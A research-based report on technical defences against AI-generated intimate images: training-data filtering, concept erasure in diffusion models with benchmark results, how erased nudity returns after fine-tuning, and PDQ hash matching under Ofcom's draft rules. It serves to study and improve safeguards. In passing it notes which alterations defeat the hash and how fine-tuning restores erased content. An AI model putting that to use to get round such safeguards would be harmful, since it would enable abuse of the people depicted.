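Stability AI tried filtering out nudity while keeping pictures of people, on a model that the public used. It had trained Stable Diffusion 1 on largely unfiltered web data. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered the data with the LAION classifier, which scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the cut-off as 0.1, so the filter removed even pictures that the classifier rated only slightly likely to be unsafe.

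Users protested. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, replied that nobody could explain why it should publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children, The Decoder reported. He also said that users could fine-tune nudity back in. The company loosened the filter within weeks because it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), which made it harder for users to generate good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company trained the model further with a cut-off of 0.98. LAION later chose a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most sexual images, so version 2.1 was probably trained on many of them.

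Two studies compared the model generations. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, most of them sexual, ten times on each version and calculated the share of pictures that a safety checker flagged. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the models tagged for sexual content on Civitai, a site where people share fine-tuned versions.

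| Version | Nudity filter | Share of pictures flagged (Wu and colleagues) | Sexual models on Civitai (Kamachee and colleagues) | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | None or little | 20.9% | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 14.4% | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 11.3% | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Kamachee and colleagues treat the drop from 37,075 sexual models to 186 as a success for filtering, while noting that it is only a correlation. The ratios in the last column imply that version 2 also had only about 930 non-sexual models, against some 76,000 for version 1, so people hardly used version 2 for anything. Sexual use fell by a factor of about 200 in absolute terms, but only by about 2.5 relative to other use. Some of version 2's general unpopularity was due to the filter, since users complained about the missing nudity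 as well as the poorly rendered people. The true effect of filtering probably lies somewhere between the two factors.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about Stable Diffusion XL's training data. Wu and colleagues guessed from the model's low share of flagged pictures that Stability AI had filtered the data. Kamachee and colleagues concluded from its popularity for sexual content that the company had resumed training on sexual images. Stability AI has not said which is true, and neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Both observations can hold, because a model can produce few flagged pictures as released and still be an excellent base for fine-tuning. Tests of the unmodified model are therefore a poor guide to what people will do with an open one.

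### Developers that filter now

Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, is the clearest recent case of a developer that filters nudity. Black Forest Labs (2026) wrote in February that it removes several categories of nude and pornographic material before training, along with known child abuse material, which the Internet Watch Foundation helps it identify. One of its reasons is that users might otherwise combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. After training, it also fine-tunes its models to suppress some concepts. It does not say what share of nude images its filter catches, and its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, mentions only "steps" to filter harmful content. ISD names Flux among the models that nudify tools are typically built on. This could mean that filtering did not help much, that the tools use versions from before the filter, or that their makers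 undid its effect by fine-tuning.

There is less evidence on video models. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight families. Two of the developers said they had filtered sexual content from the training data, one only in an email and the other, Alibaba, in a single sentence of its report on its Wan model. Yet Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual video models found on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the non-sexual ones. Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was weak or users got around a good one by fine-tuning. None of the ten developers reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning, the most important test for an open model.

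### The case for filtering anyway

Creţu and colleagues, who considered determined offenders, conclude that filtering images of children from the training data gives open-weight models no protection. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make synthetic intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may not bother with a model that needs fine-tuning first. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find the films.

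The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a pupil who uses a nudify app never fine-tunes a model. The app's operator does it once for all the customers. Filtering raises the operator's costs, but the increase is small when spread over thousands of users. Filtering protects more on a hosted service, where users can only enter text prompts into the original model, and it can back up refusals there.

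The effect of filtering also depends on which other models are available. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using version 1, which they had already downloaded and which was nearly as good. Filtering leaves such users worse off only when the filtered model is clearly better than every unfiltered one. Developers of video models are better placed to achieve this than Stability AI was, because the technology is still improving quickly and today's unfiltered models will soon look dated. This would work only if nearly all of the leading developers filtered their training data.

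## Experiments on erasing sexual content from trained models

Dataset filtering has to happen before training, and few developers can afford to train a large model twice. Concept erasure edits the finished model instead, which can take little computation. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 14 minutes on one graphics processor. But the model has already learned from sexual images, and an edit may block the usual way of generating them without removing what the model learned.

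### Fine-tuning a model away from a concept

Researchers still compare new methods with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which dates from 2023. It exploits the way a diffusion model follows a prompt. The model estimates the noise in a half-finished picture once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the difference shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. ESD trains the model to pull the opposite way when the prompt names the unwanted concept. *CRCE* (2025) and Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, both set out the method. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

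L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − [ε_θ*(x_t, ∅, t) − η · (ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅, t))]‖²

- x_t is a noisy picture, and t is the step number, which tells the network how much noise to expect.
- c is a prompt for the unwanted concept, such as "nudity", and ∅ is an empty prompt.
- θ* stands for the weights of the original model, which stay frozen, and θ for the weights of a copy, which training changes.
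- ε_θ* and ε_θ are the noise estimates that the original and the copy produce.
- η sets how hard to push away from the concept.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between the copy's estimate and the target in square brackets.

A training step begins with static, which the program denoises part of the way under the prompt "nudity" to get x_t. The frozen original model then estimates the noise in x_t twice, once with that prompt and once with an empty one. Suppose that at one point in the picture the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.5. The prompt has added 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The copy being trained also estimates 0.8 at first when given the prompt "nudity", so the program adjusts the copy's weights slightly to bring its estimate closer to 0.2. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) repeats such a step 200 times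 per edit. The developer needs no pictures of the concept, because the model generates the images used in training.

The empty prompt is a poor target because it does not specify what the picture should show instead. Kim, Cha and colleagues point out that steering "nudity" towards it also disturbs related concepts such as "person", so they use a clothed version of the same picture as the target. Xiang and colleagues similarly use 109 pairs of nude and clothed pictures, and they train the model both with and without a prompt so that the effect depends less on the wording.

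*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of edited models, which take a different path from static to finished picture than the original did and may pass through half-finished pictures they weren't trained on. The method has the edited model generate a whole picture and compares each step with the one the frozen original would take from the same point under a safe prompt. The training also includes harmless prompts to help preserve the model's other abilities.

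### Editing the weights with a formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no gradual training. Text influences the picture through cross-attention layers, where tables of numbers turn each word into a signal for the rest of the network. If e is the list of numbers that represents a word and W is such a table, the signal is We. UCE replaces the original table W₀ with the W that minimises

Σ ‖W e_i − W₀ e_i*‖² + Σ ‖W e_k − W₀ e_k‖²

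The first sum covers the unwanted words e_i, each with a harmless replacement e_i*, and the second covers the words e_k that should keep their meaning. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, so a formula gives the best W directly. UCE is therefore very fast, but it changes only how the model responds to words and leaves the layers that draw bodies unchanged.

### Steering each picture during generation

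Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene every time the model runs. Safe Latent Diffusion steers denoising away from unsafe content. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on prompts with and without the concept and records the values inside the network. It then finds the values that matter more for the concept and overwrites them with harmless ones during generation.

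*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with groups of harmful and harmless examples. If the prompt resembles the harmful ones, the system generates a picture that the user does not see, finds the regions with harmful content and blurs them. The user gets a partly blurred picture instead of a refusal, so someone probing the safeguard learns less.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that adding steering to an erased model barely improved results for violence and made them worse for nudity. This steering uses a written description of the unwanted content to push the model's output away from it. An erased model no longer responds properly to those words, even if it can still draw what they describe, so erasure partly disables the steering.

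### How researchers measure erasure

The standard test set, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), contains 4,703 prompts collected from real users. Researchers generate pictures from these prompts and run NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, on the results. They also use harmless prompts to check whether erasure has damaged the model's other pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better).

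Counts of exposed body parts can overstate how much sexual content a model produces. Sun and colleagues counted 665 in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 302 of them were armpits, bellies and feet. Newer models do not clearly do better on this measure. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports 602 detections for FLUX.1 Schnell and *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports 605 for FLUX.1 dev, both before any erasure.

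Results for the same method also vary enormously between papers. The table compares four papers' tests of ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

| Test | Before ESD | After ESD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: share of I2P pictures flagged | 34.7% | 31.2% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues: body parts, 931 sexual I2P prompts | – | – | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues: body parts, all I2P prompts | 665 | 123 | 82% |
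| Xiang and colleagues: share of pictures flagged by NudeNet | 94.1% | 21.2% | 77% |
| Xiang and colleagues: share flagged by a stricter judge | 35.6% | 2.5% | 93% |

The papers used different prompts, counted different things, and may have used different variants of ESD. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) distinguishes ESD-x, meant for concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's style, from ESD-u, meant for concepts like nudity that can appear without being named. Percentages from different papers are therefore of little use for comparing rival methods.

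Xiang and colleagues built their stricter judge because NudeNet kept flagging men's torsos, suits of armour and puppets. The new judge combines NudeNet with a model that answers questions about the picture, and it counts only clearly recognisable nudity. On 83 pictures with known labels, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 labelled as containing nudity. The choice of detector affects which erasure method looks best. In one test with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the stricter judge found no nudity in VisualErase's output, while NudeNet flagged 30.5% of cases, a higher rate than for three of the older methods.

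Strictness is also a problem for synthetic intimate images because the judge counts underwear and swimwear as successful suppression, even though a sexualised bikini picture of a real woman, made without her consent, is still abuse.

### An older model and a newer one

Zheng and colleagues tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and on Z-Image, an open-weight model from late 2025. Z-Image uses flow matching, so its network estimates which way to move the picture at each step instead of estimating the noise. ESD was written for the older design, so the researchers built an equivalent for Z-Image. The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity, for I2P and for four sets of prompts that other researchers had optimised to get past safeguards.

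| | Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | Stable Diffusion 1.4, optimised prompts | Z-Image, I2P | Z-Image, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 34.7% | 58–83% | 10.6% | 18–46% |
| ESD or equivalent | 31.2% | 51–83% | 1.8% | 0.5–19% |
| UCE | 8.2% | 14–44% | – | – |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.5% | 0–2% | 1.1% | 0–3% |

The unedited Z-Image produces nudity much less often than Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the prompts come from ordinary users. It can still produce nudity when given optimised prompts, so the low figure partly reflects how it responds to I2P's wording. OPSD-Erase reduced the nudity rate on I2P to about 1% or less for both models. It left FID almost unchanged on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 27.18 to 27.23). On Z-Image, it lowered GenEval, a test of whether a model draws the objects a prompt asks for, only from 61.2 to 59.1. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which steers flow-matching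 models during generation, came close on I2P, at 1.5% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but lowered GenEval to 53.6.

In the security game, an attacker with a 10.6% success rate per attempt needs 27 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and an attacker with a 1.1% rate needs about 279. At ten seconds per attempt, the wait grows from under five minutes to three quarters of an hour, which many casual users would not accept. But these rates are averages over many prompts, and someone who finds a prompt that works can keep using it. Zheng and colleagues also ran the same prompt sets on both models and did not search for new prompts to defeat their method, so a determined person may succeed more often than the table suggests.

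Other recent methods also do well against ordinary prompts. By the stricter judge, VisualErase produced no nudity, but neither did five of the eight older methods in the same comparison. Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected body parts on four prompt sets, partly because it blurs the regions that NudeNet would otherwise recognise. ESD removed 64% to 85% of them. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developer had loosened its nudity filter, produced 48% to 66% fewer detected body parts than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

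Xiang and colleagues also tried to recover nudity from the models. Their most effective attempt succeeded in 39% to 47.5% of cases against the eight older methods, about as often as against the unedited model (42.4%). It never succeeded against VisualErase when judged by their stricter standard.

### When a broken model looks safe

A model that can no longer draw anything properly after an edit can still get an excellent score for erasure, because a nudity detector finds nothing in a picture of static.

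Erasing unsafe content can also damage a model's other abilities, as Zheng and colleagues found when they tried to erase seven kinds of it from Z-Image at once. Their ESD equivalent cut the share of unsafe pictures from 12.2% to 1.3%, while OPSD-Erase cut it only to 4.1%. But the ESD equivalent also lowered the model's GenEval score from 61.2 to 14.5, which means the model had largely stopped following prompts of any kind. With OPSD-Erase, the score was 55.2. SalUn, an older method, showed a milder version of the problem in Xiang and colleagues' tests. It scored 0% for nudity on ordinary prompts, but its FID more than doubled, from 14.0 to 31.1.

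Researchers can miss smaller losses in image quality if their harmless prompts are too far from the erased concept. A nudity edit could leave images of landscapes intact but degrade those of swimmers, breastfeeding mothers or life drawing. Tests of such an edit should therefore include plenty of clothed people and some lawful borderline subjects.

### Erased content that comes back

People who download a model often fine-tune it for purposes unrelated to sex. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether erasure survives such fine-tuning. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited models on material of the same general kind as the erased content. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of different celebrities. They called the return of erased content "concept resurgence".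 The table shows how often four of the methods let the erased content through on Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

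ESD lost nearly all of its erasure of celebrities, although the extra training used no pictures of the erased people. UCE lost far less, and the researchers suspect this is because it directly redirects the unwanted name to something general, such as "a person". Its stability in the last column is less impressive, because 65% of those pictures were already unsafe before the extra training. UCE's closed-form edit is better suited to a concept tied to a name than to violence, which has no single name.

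Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear diffusion model. Let C be the set of directions in which erasure has blanked out the model, and let γ be the smallest overlap between C and any direction that the new training data would change. Even after perfect erasure, the part of the training signal that falls inside C has a size of at least

2 · √(1 − a_t) · √γ

where a_t is the share from the noise formula, which falls towards 0 as noise increases. If γ is above zero, harmless training starts to rebuild what erasure removed. The bound guarantees nothing if even one direction in the new data misses C entirely, and real image models are not linear. Still, it explains why the new pictures need not contain the erased concept, only share some features with it.

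The "unsafe" category in these experiments did not include nudity. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested nudity in *Safety Alignment Backfires* by erasing it with ESD and then fine-tuning on pictures of Pokémon. The share of nude pictures rose from 0.74% to 5.78% when both the erasure and the fine-tuning used adapters, and from 1.80% to 2.88% when both changed the whole model. In both cases the model began producing nudity again before it had picked up the cartoon style, so stopping the training early would not help. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found the same weakness in FLUX, a newer model: 12 of 43 pictures rated safe after an edit lost that rating after fine-tuning.

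Some methods partly protect an erasure from later training. Kim, Choi and colleagues put the erasure in its own adapter, detach it during later training and reattach it afterwards, which works for users who want to keep the safeguard. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that some attention heads, small units inside the attention layers, tend to drift back towards their original behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning, so their method edits other parts of the model. They report that it resists recovery better than earlier methods, and argue that every erasure test should include later fine-tuning. But the training they consider is unrelated to the erased concept, and someone who wants nudity back can train on nude pictures.

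### Consent is not a visual concept

All of these methods depend on something visible, or on words for something visible, so they can target nudity but not lack of consent. Suppose a woman commissions a synthetic nude of herself, and a former colleague produces an identical file without asking her. Only the colleague's file is a synthetic intimate image, but no loss that compares pictures or prompts can remove one and keep the other. A developer who wants to prevent the abusive picture through erasure has to remove nudity for everyone, including artists and consenting adults, or remove the person's likeness.

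Removing a likeness works best for people whose names the model already links to their faces. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable Taylor Swift for every ordinary prompt before erasure and for none after VisualErase. For a private individual, the model has no such link to erase, and somebody adds her likeness later by supplying photographs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes IMMA, a method that changes a model in advance so that it resists such additions. This is closer to what a private victim needs, but it would also block people who want to generate pictures of themselves.

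A synthetic intimate image needs both nudity and a person's likeness, so erasing nudity alone could in principle prevent the harm. But making an adapter of a person involves fine-tuning, which can restore erased content. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that erased content returns more strongly when the new data resemble it, and photographs of people resemble nude images more than the Pokémon images in their experiments do. An adapter made from holiday photographs might therefore both supply the victim's likeness and revive some of the erased nudity. The Pokémon experiments did not measure how large that effect would be.

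Image editing is another gap. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts and say their results do not cover editing tools, but a nudify app typically starts from a photograph. A model that no longer responds to the word "nudity" could still fill in a masked region of a photograph with skin if the layers that generate skin still work.

### Downloaded copies and the value of defaults

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without steering or output filters, because these are extra code around the model. Kamachee and colleagues note that users of the first Stable Diffusion could easily turn off its filter. An edit to the weights lasts longer if the developer never releases the unedited version. Fine-tuning may still undo it, but recent papers often set that problem aside. Zheng and colleagues exclude it because retraining can in principle restore anything, and *TEA* (2026) leaves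 people who modify the weights to future work. Erasure also does almost nothing to stop a skilled person who already has a suitable older model.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles can reduce harm without preventing it completely. They compare Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released a few months earlier as a hosted service with filtered training data and several other safeguards. Researchers got some sexual pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make synthetic intimate images of particular people. The comparison cannot show the effect of erasure alone, because OpenAI combined many safeguards and kept the model's weights private. It does suggest that imperfect obstacles can reduce harm when they apply to everyone by default.

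The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because people who cannot undo an erasure themselves can download an adapter from someone who has. Civitai said its users trained 446,000 adapters there in 2024. People still have to find the right file, and platforms that host such files can remove them.

Erasing sexual content by default probably helps most in products whose makers have no interest in nudity but give safety little thought. When a small company builds a photo editor on a released model, it inherits whatever sexual content the developer left in the model. Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested had no safeguards, and an erased model might have blocked some abuse without any work by the apps' makers, at least if the erasure also covered edits to photographs. Users of such an app cannot replace the model on the company's servers, but the operator of a nudify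 app would undo the erasure.

A company can accidentally undo the developer's erasure of sexual content by fine-tuning the model on its own harmless pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer is responsible for making the erasure permanent or whether responsibility passes to the company. The developer cannot promise permanence with current methods, but the company can at least repeat the nudity tests after each update, before its customers get the new version.

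## Laboratory tests of perceptual hash matching

To stop a synthetic intimate image from spreading, a platform has to recognise it when it reappears, usually in a slightly altered file.

A JPEG photograph and a lower-quality copy of it look alike on a phone. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, produces 256 bits for each file, and about half of those bits differ, as they would for any two unrelated files. PDQ, a perceptual hash, also produces 256 bits, but McKeown and Buchanan (2022) found that heavy compression changed only two or three of them on average across 250,000 photographs (*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*).

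A cryptographic hash practically never matches the wrong file, so it is the safer tool for finding exact copies. But platforms often recompress pictures when users upload them, so someone who downloads an image from one site and posts it on another may be posting a file that no longer matches the original's hash.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ openly in 2019 as a standard that companies could share, according to docs.rs' *pdqhash 0.1.1*. Outsiders can test it much more easily than Microsoft's older PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses only for child safety. The documentation for one version of the program, on the software catalogue pkg.go.dev, lists these steps:

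1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale, giving each pixel the brightness 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
3. Blur the result and shrink it to a grid of 64 by 64 values, which removes fine detail.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of light and dark waves, and keep the strengths of 256 broad waves (16 by 16).
5. Find the median of the 256 strengths, then write 1 for each strength above it and 0 for each of the others.

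If f(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y of the grid, the strength of the wave with u half-cycles across the picture and v half-cycles down it is, apart from a constant factor,

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

where the sum runs over all 4,096 points.

Recompression mostly disturbs fine detail, which step 3 removes. Higher contrast multiplies every strength and the median by the same amount, so the bits stay the same. Cropping is more damaging because it shifts the whole picture relative to the waves. Mirroring reverses the sign of every strength with an odd u, which is half of them. Since the median is usually close to zero, about half of the bits flip, and the mirrored copy's hash matches the original's no better than an unrelated picture's would.

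A nearly blank picture has only weak waves, so a little noise can change its bits. PDQ therefore produces a quality score based on how much detail the 64 by 64 grid contains. Different versions of the program may give slightly different fingerprints for the same file because they shrink pictures differently, according to pkg.go.dev. This could matter when a victim's phone makes the fingerprint and a platform's server checks for matches, although the usual threshold allows a few bits to differ.

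### Distance and threshold

A program compares two fingerprints by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, the distance between 10110010 and 10010011 is 2, because the third and eighth bits differ. Meta's documentation for PDQ, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance is 31 or less, so up to 12% of the bits may differ.

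McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of different photographs and found a mean distance of exactly 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. The threshold is nearly twelve standard deviations below that mean. Two unrelated pictures would match less than once in 10³⁶ comparisons if each bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the hashes of real photographs are not that random. The closest pair in the test differed by only 10 bits, probably because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates and the collection still contained near-copies. In practice, most false matches involve pictures that look alike.

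A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures that look similar. *MONET* (2026), which describes a cleaned training set for image generators, shows this with a related 64-bit hash. Up to a distance of 4 bits, the matches were copies with slight changes in compression, resolution or colour. At greater distances, the matches began to include unrelated pictures with a similar layout. Intimate pictures could be prone to such false matches, since many of them show one person in the middle of a plain room.

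### Which copies still match

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. The researchers stored fingerprints of 98,985 product photographs and looked up 2,000 of the photographs after 35 kinds of alteration. PDQ, a perceptual hash, matched images almost perfectly after recompression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour. But it never ranked the right original first after a crop that kept 70% of each side, a rotation of 15 degrees, or placement inside a screenshot template or on top of another photograph.

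McKeown and Buchanan's test is older but used ordinary photographs from Flickr and measured smaller changes. The table converts their average distances to bits. Two images match if the distance between their hashes is 31 bits or less.

| Change to the photograph | Mean PDQ distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlarged by half | 6 |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 18 |
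| Small logo and text in a corner | 26 |
| 5% cropped from every side | 83 |
| Black border added | 101 |
| Mirrored | 127 |
| A different photograph altogether | 128 |

The average copy with a logo and text still matches, but the hash distances varied so much that a sizeable minority would not. Cropping is more worrying because removing even 5% from each side usually prevents a match, and people trim pictures to fit a profile or remove the edge of a screen without trying to avoid detection.

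Kazempourradi and colleagues found that, at a strict threshold, PDQ detected an average of 49.5% of copies across all the versions they tried. The researchers chose the alterations and gave each the same weight, so this figure is not an estimate for any real platform. The earlier illustrative calculation set m, the share of copies that the software matches, at 0.9. If 70% of reposted copies were only saved again and 30% were crops or screenshots that PDQ misses, m would be about 0.7, and hash matching would prevent 8.4% of views, down from 10.8%. Finding out which value of m is more accurate would require counting how often people repost intimate images in each of these ways.

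Some of the misses are easy to fix. When Kazempourradi and colleagues also looked up flipped and quarter-turned versions of each upload, PDQ's detection rate rose to 54.6% without losing precision. Hashes that use machine learning do better on crops and small rotations. At the same strict false-match rate, the best of them detected 75.5% of copies, although its makers had trained it on data that others may not use commercially. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook chart that places such methods among those that find more altered copies but need more computing power. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images with PDQ costs only $1.29 in rented computer time.

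Learned fingerprints may also reveal more about the picture than PDQ ones. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to rebuild thumbnails from fingerprints alone. With learned fingerprints, the thumbnails showed recognisable colours, layout and type of object, and up to 1.9% of them were good enough to identify the right picture among 5,000. With PDQ the figure was 0.2%, compared with 0.02% for blind guessing. Someone who shares a PDQ fingerprint therefore reveals a little about the picture, but much less than by sharing the picture itself.

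All of these figures concern ordinary changes, and somebody who deliberately sets out to defeat a perceptual hash can often do so.

### Fingerprints for video

Meta offers two ways to fingerprint video with PDQ. The simpler one, vPDQ, fingerprints individual frames and counts how many two videos share. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' test, it took one frame per second and looked for a frame in the stored video whose fingerprint differed by at most 31 bits. The other, TMK+PDQF, computes a description of each frame and averages these over several time periods to produce a single signature for the whole video. This signature is 256 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ fingerprint.

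The researchers stored 120 short clips among several hundred others and altered them in 24 ways. At thresholds meant to wrongly match 1% of unrelated clips, vPDQ detected 57.7% of the altered clips and TMK+PDQF 63.1%. The thresholds actually matched 3.2% and 6.6% of unrelated clips. These error rates are very uncertain because they rest on only 20 source clips, many from the same films. The two methods failed on different material. On simulated screen recordings, TMK+PDQF ranked the right original first for 99% of clips and vPDQ for none.

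A platform can do either only if its database holds perceptual fingerprints of videos. Where it does not, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) allow cryptographic matching, which fails once a platform re-encodes the file. This gap is large, since a third of the files that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan were videos.

### A billion uploads

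Even when a matcher is very accurate, most of its matches can be false if the images it is meant to detect are rare. A platform might receive a billion uploads, 500 of which are copies of fingerprinted intimate images. If its software finds 90% of the copies and wrongly matches one in a million of the other uploads, it will report 450 true matches and about 1,000 false ones, so only 31% of its matches will be correct.

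| Setting | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion uploads, one false match per million | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Looser threshold: 95% of copies found, ten false matches per million | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| Smaller site: a million uploads with the same 500 copies | 450 | 1 | 99.8% |

In this example, loosening the threshold finds 25 more copies but also produces 9,000 more false matches. As the smaller site shows, matches are far more reliable on a site where people often post intimate images than on a general social network, at least if the false-match rate is the same. The rate may be higher on such a site, because nude pictures probably resemble one another more than they resemble holiday photos.

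One false match per million uploads is also a demanding assumption. If a database holds N fingerprints and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, an upload produces N × p false matches on average. With ten million fingerprints, p would have to be one in ten trillion. Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure rates anywhere near that low. They had set PDQ's threshold to allow about one false match per hundred new pictures, and 267 of 26,820 matched wrongly. Many of these were near-copies of stored designs, such as the same artwork on a different phone case. To confirm a rate of one per million with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about three million new pictures without a false match.

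### Who checks the matches

In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) reminded the platforms it covers that it expected them to have hash matching, or something equally effective, in place by 30 September. Its May draft of the rules requires each platform to balance precision (the share of matches that are right) against recall (the share of copies it finds). The platform must consider how common intimate image abuse is on its service, what proportion of its matches are false, and how well it catches those false matches. It must also keep a written record of its choice and review it at least every six months. Ofcom does not set a threshold, which makes sense given how much precision varied between sites in the example.

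Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) does not set a percentage for human review either. It recommends more review where a platform has tuned its software to favour recall, as in the second row of the table, unless another technology checks the matches. It allows less review where the platform has good reason to trust its matches and a delay would leave the image online. It also recommends that platforms consider how a mistake would harm the person who posted the picture, such as through the loss of an account or income, and how quickly they could remedy that harm.

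Reviewing every match would not be expensive on the example's figures. At one minute each, the 1,450 matches per billion uploads would take about 24 hours to review. The looser threshold raises this to about 175 hours, which is still not much for a company of that size. The greater drawback may be that more strangers would look at intimate pictures of the victims.

Ofcom also distinguishes between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone had determined that the picture was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database. Services such as StopNCII let people hash a picture on their own device without sending it anywhere, which protects their privacy but means that nobody else has checked the picture. Someone could submit the hash of a news photograph or a rival's advertisement, by mistake or out of malice. A platform could then take down a lawful picture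 even if its matching software worked perfectly.

The draft rules therefore require a platform to review the first match with an unverified hash. After that, it may remove further matches automatically if it trusts its system enough. If it changes its perceptual matching settings, it must review the next match as if it were the first.

When a reviewer finds that a matched picture is harmless, the platform's next step depends on how close the match was. If the two hashes are identical, the platform can reasonably conclude that the one in the database is wrong and have it removed. If they are only similar, the picture may be a lookalike, and the hash in the database may still belong to a real intimate image. Deleting hashes after loose matches would gradually remove protection from the people who had asked for it.

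Ofcom also wants people to look at some content that the software did not flag, such as pictures users have reported. A platform that checked only its matches could estimate its precision but not how many copies it had missed.

### New pictures of the same person

A minister told Parliament in June that the rules aim to stop people re-uploading "known non-consensual intimate images, including intimate image deepfakes" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 1st June 2026*, 2026). A newly generated picture of a woman who appears in a known image is not itself known yet. If the pose, room and lighting are different, its hash will usually be as far from the stored one as the hash of a picture of a stranger.

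Someone who leaks private photographs has a limited supply, but an image generator can keep producing new ones. Suppose an abuser posts 20 different pictures of one woman and she finds one of them. Even if the platform blocks every copy of that picture, the other 19 remain. In the earlier formula, f, the share of images that someone finds and fingerprints, is then 0.05. With the other values unchanged, hash matching prevents only 1.4% of views.

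Tests on AI-made pictures have mostly concerned copies, not new versions. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) used a million pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated images, and found that a learned hash called DinoHash recognised altered copies more reliably than Apple's NeuralHash. So an AI-made picture can have a usable fingerprint just like a photograph. (DinoHash may not be a good replacement for PDQ, though, since it detected only 24% of copies in Kazempourradi and colleagues' stricter test.)

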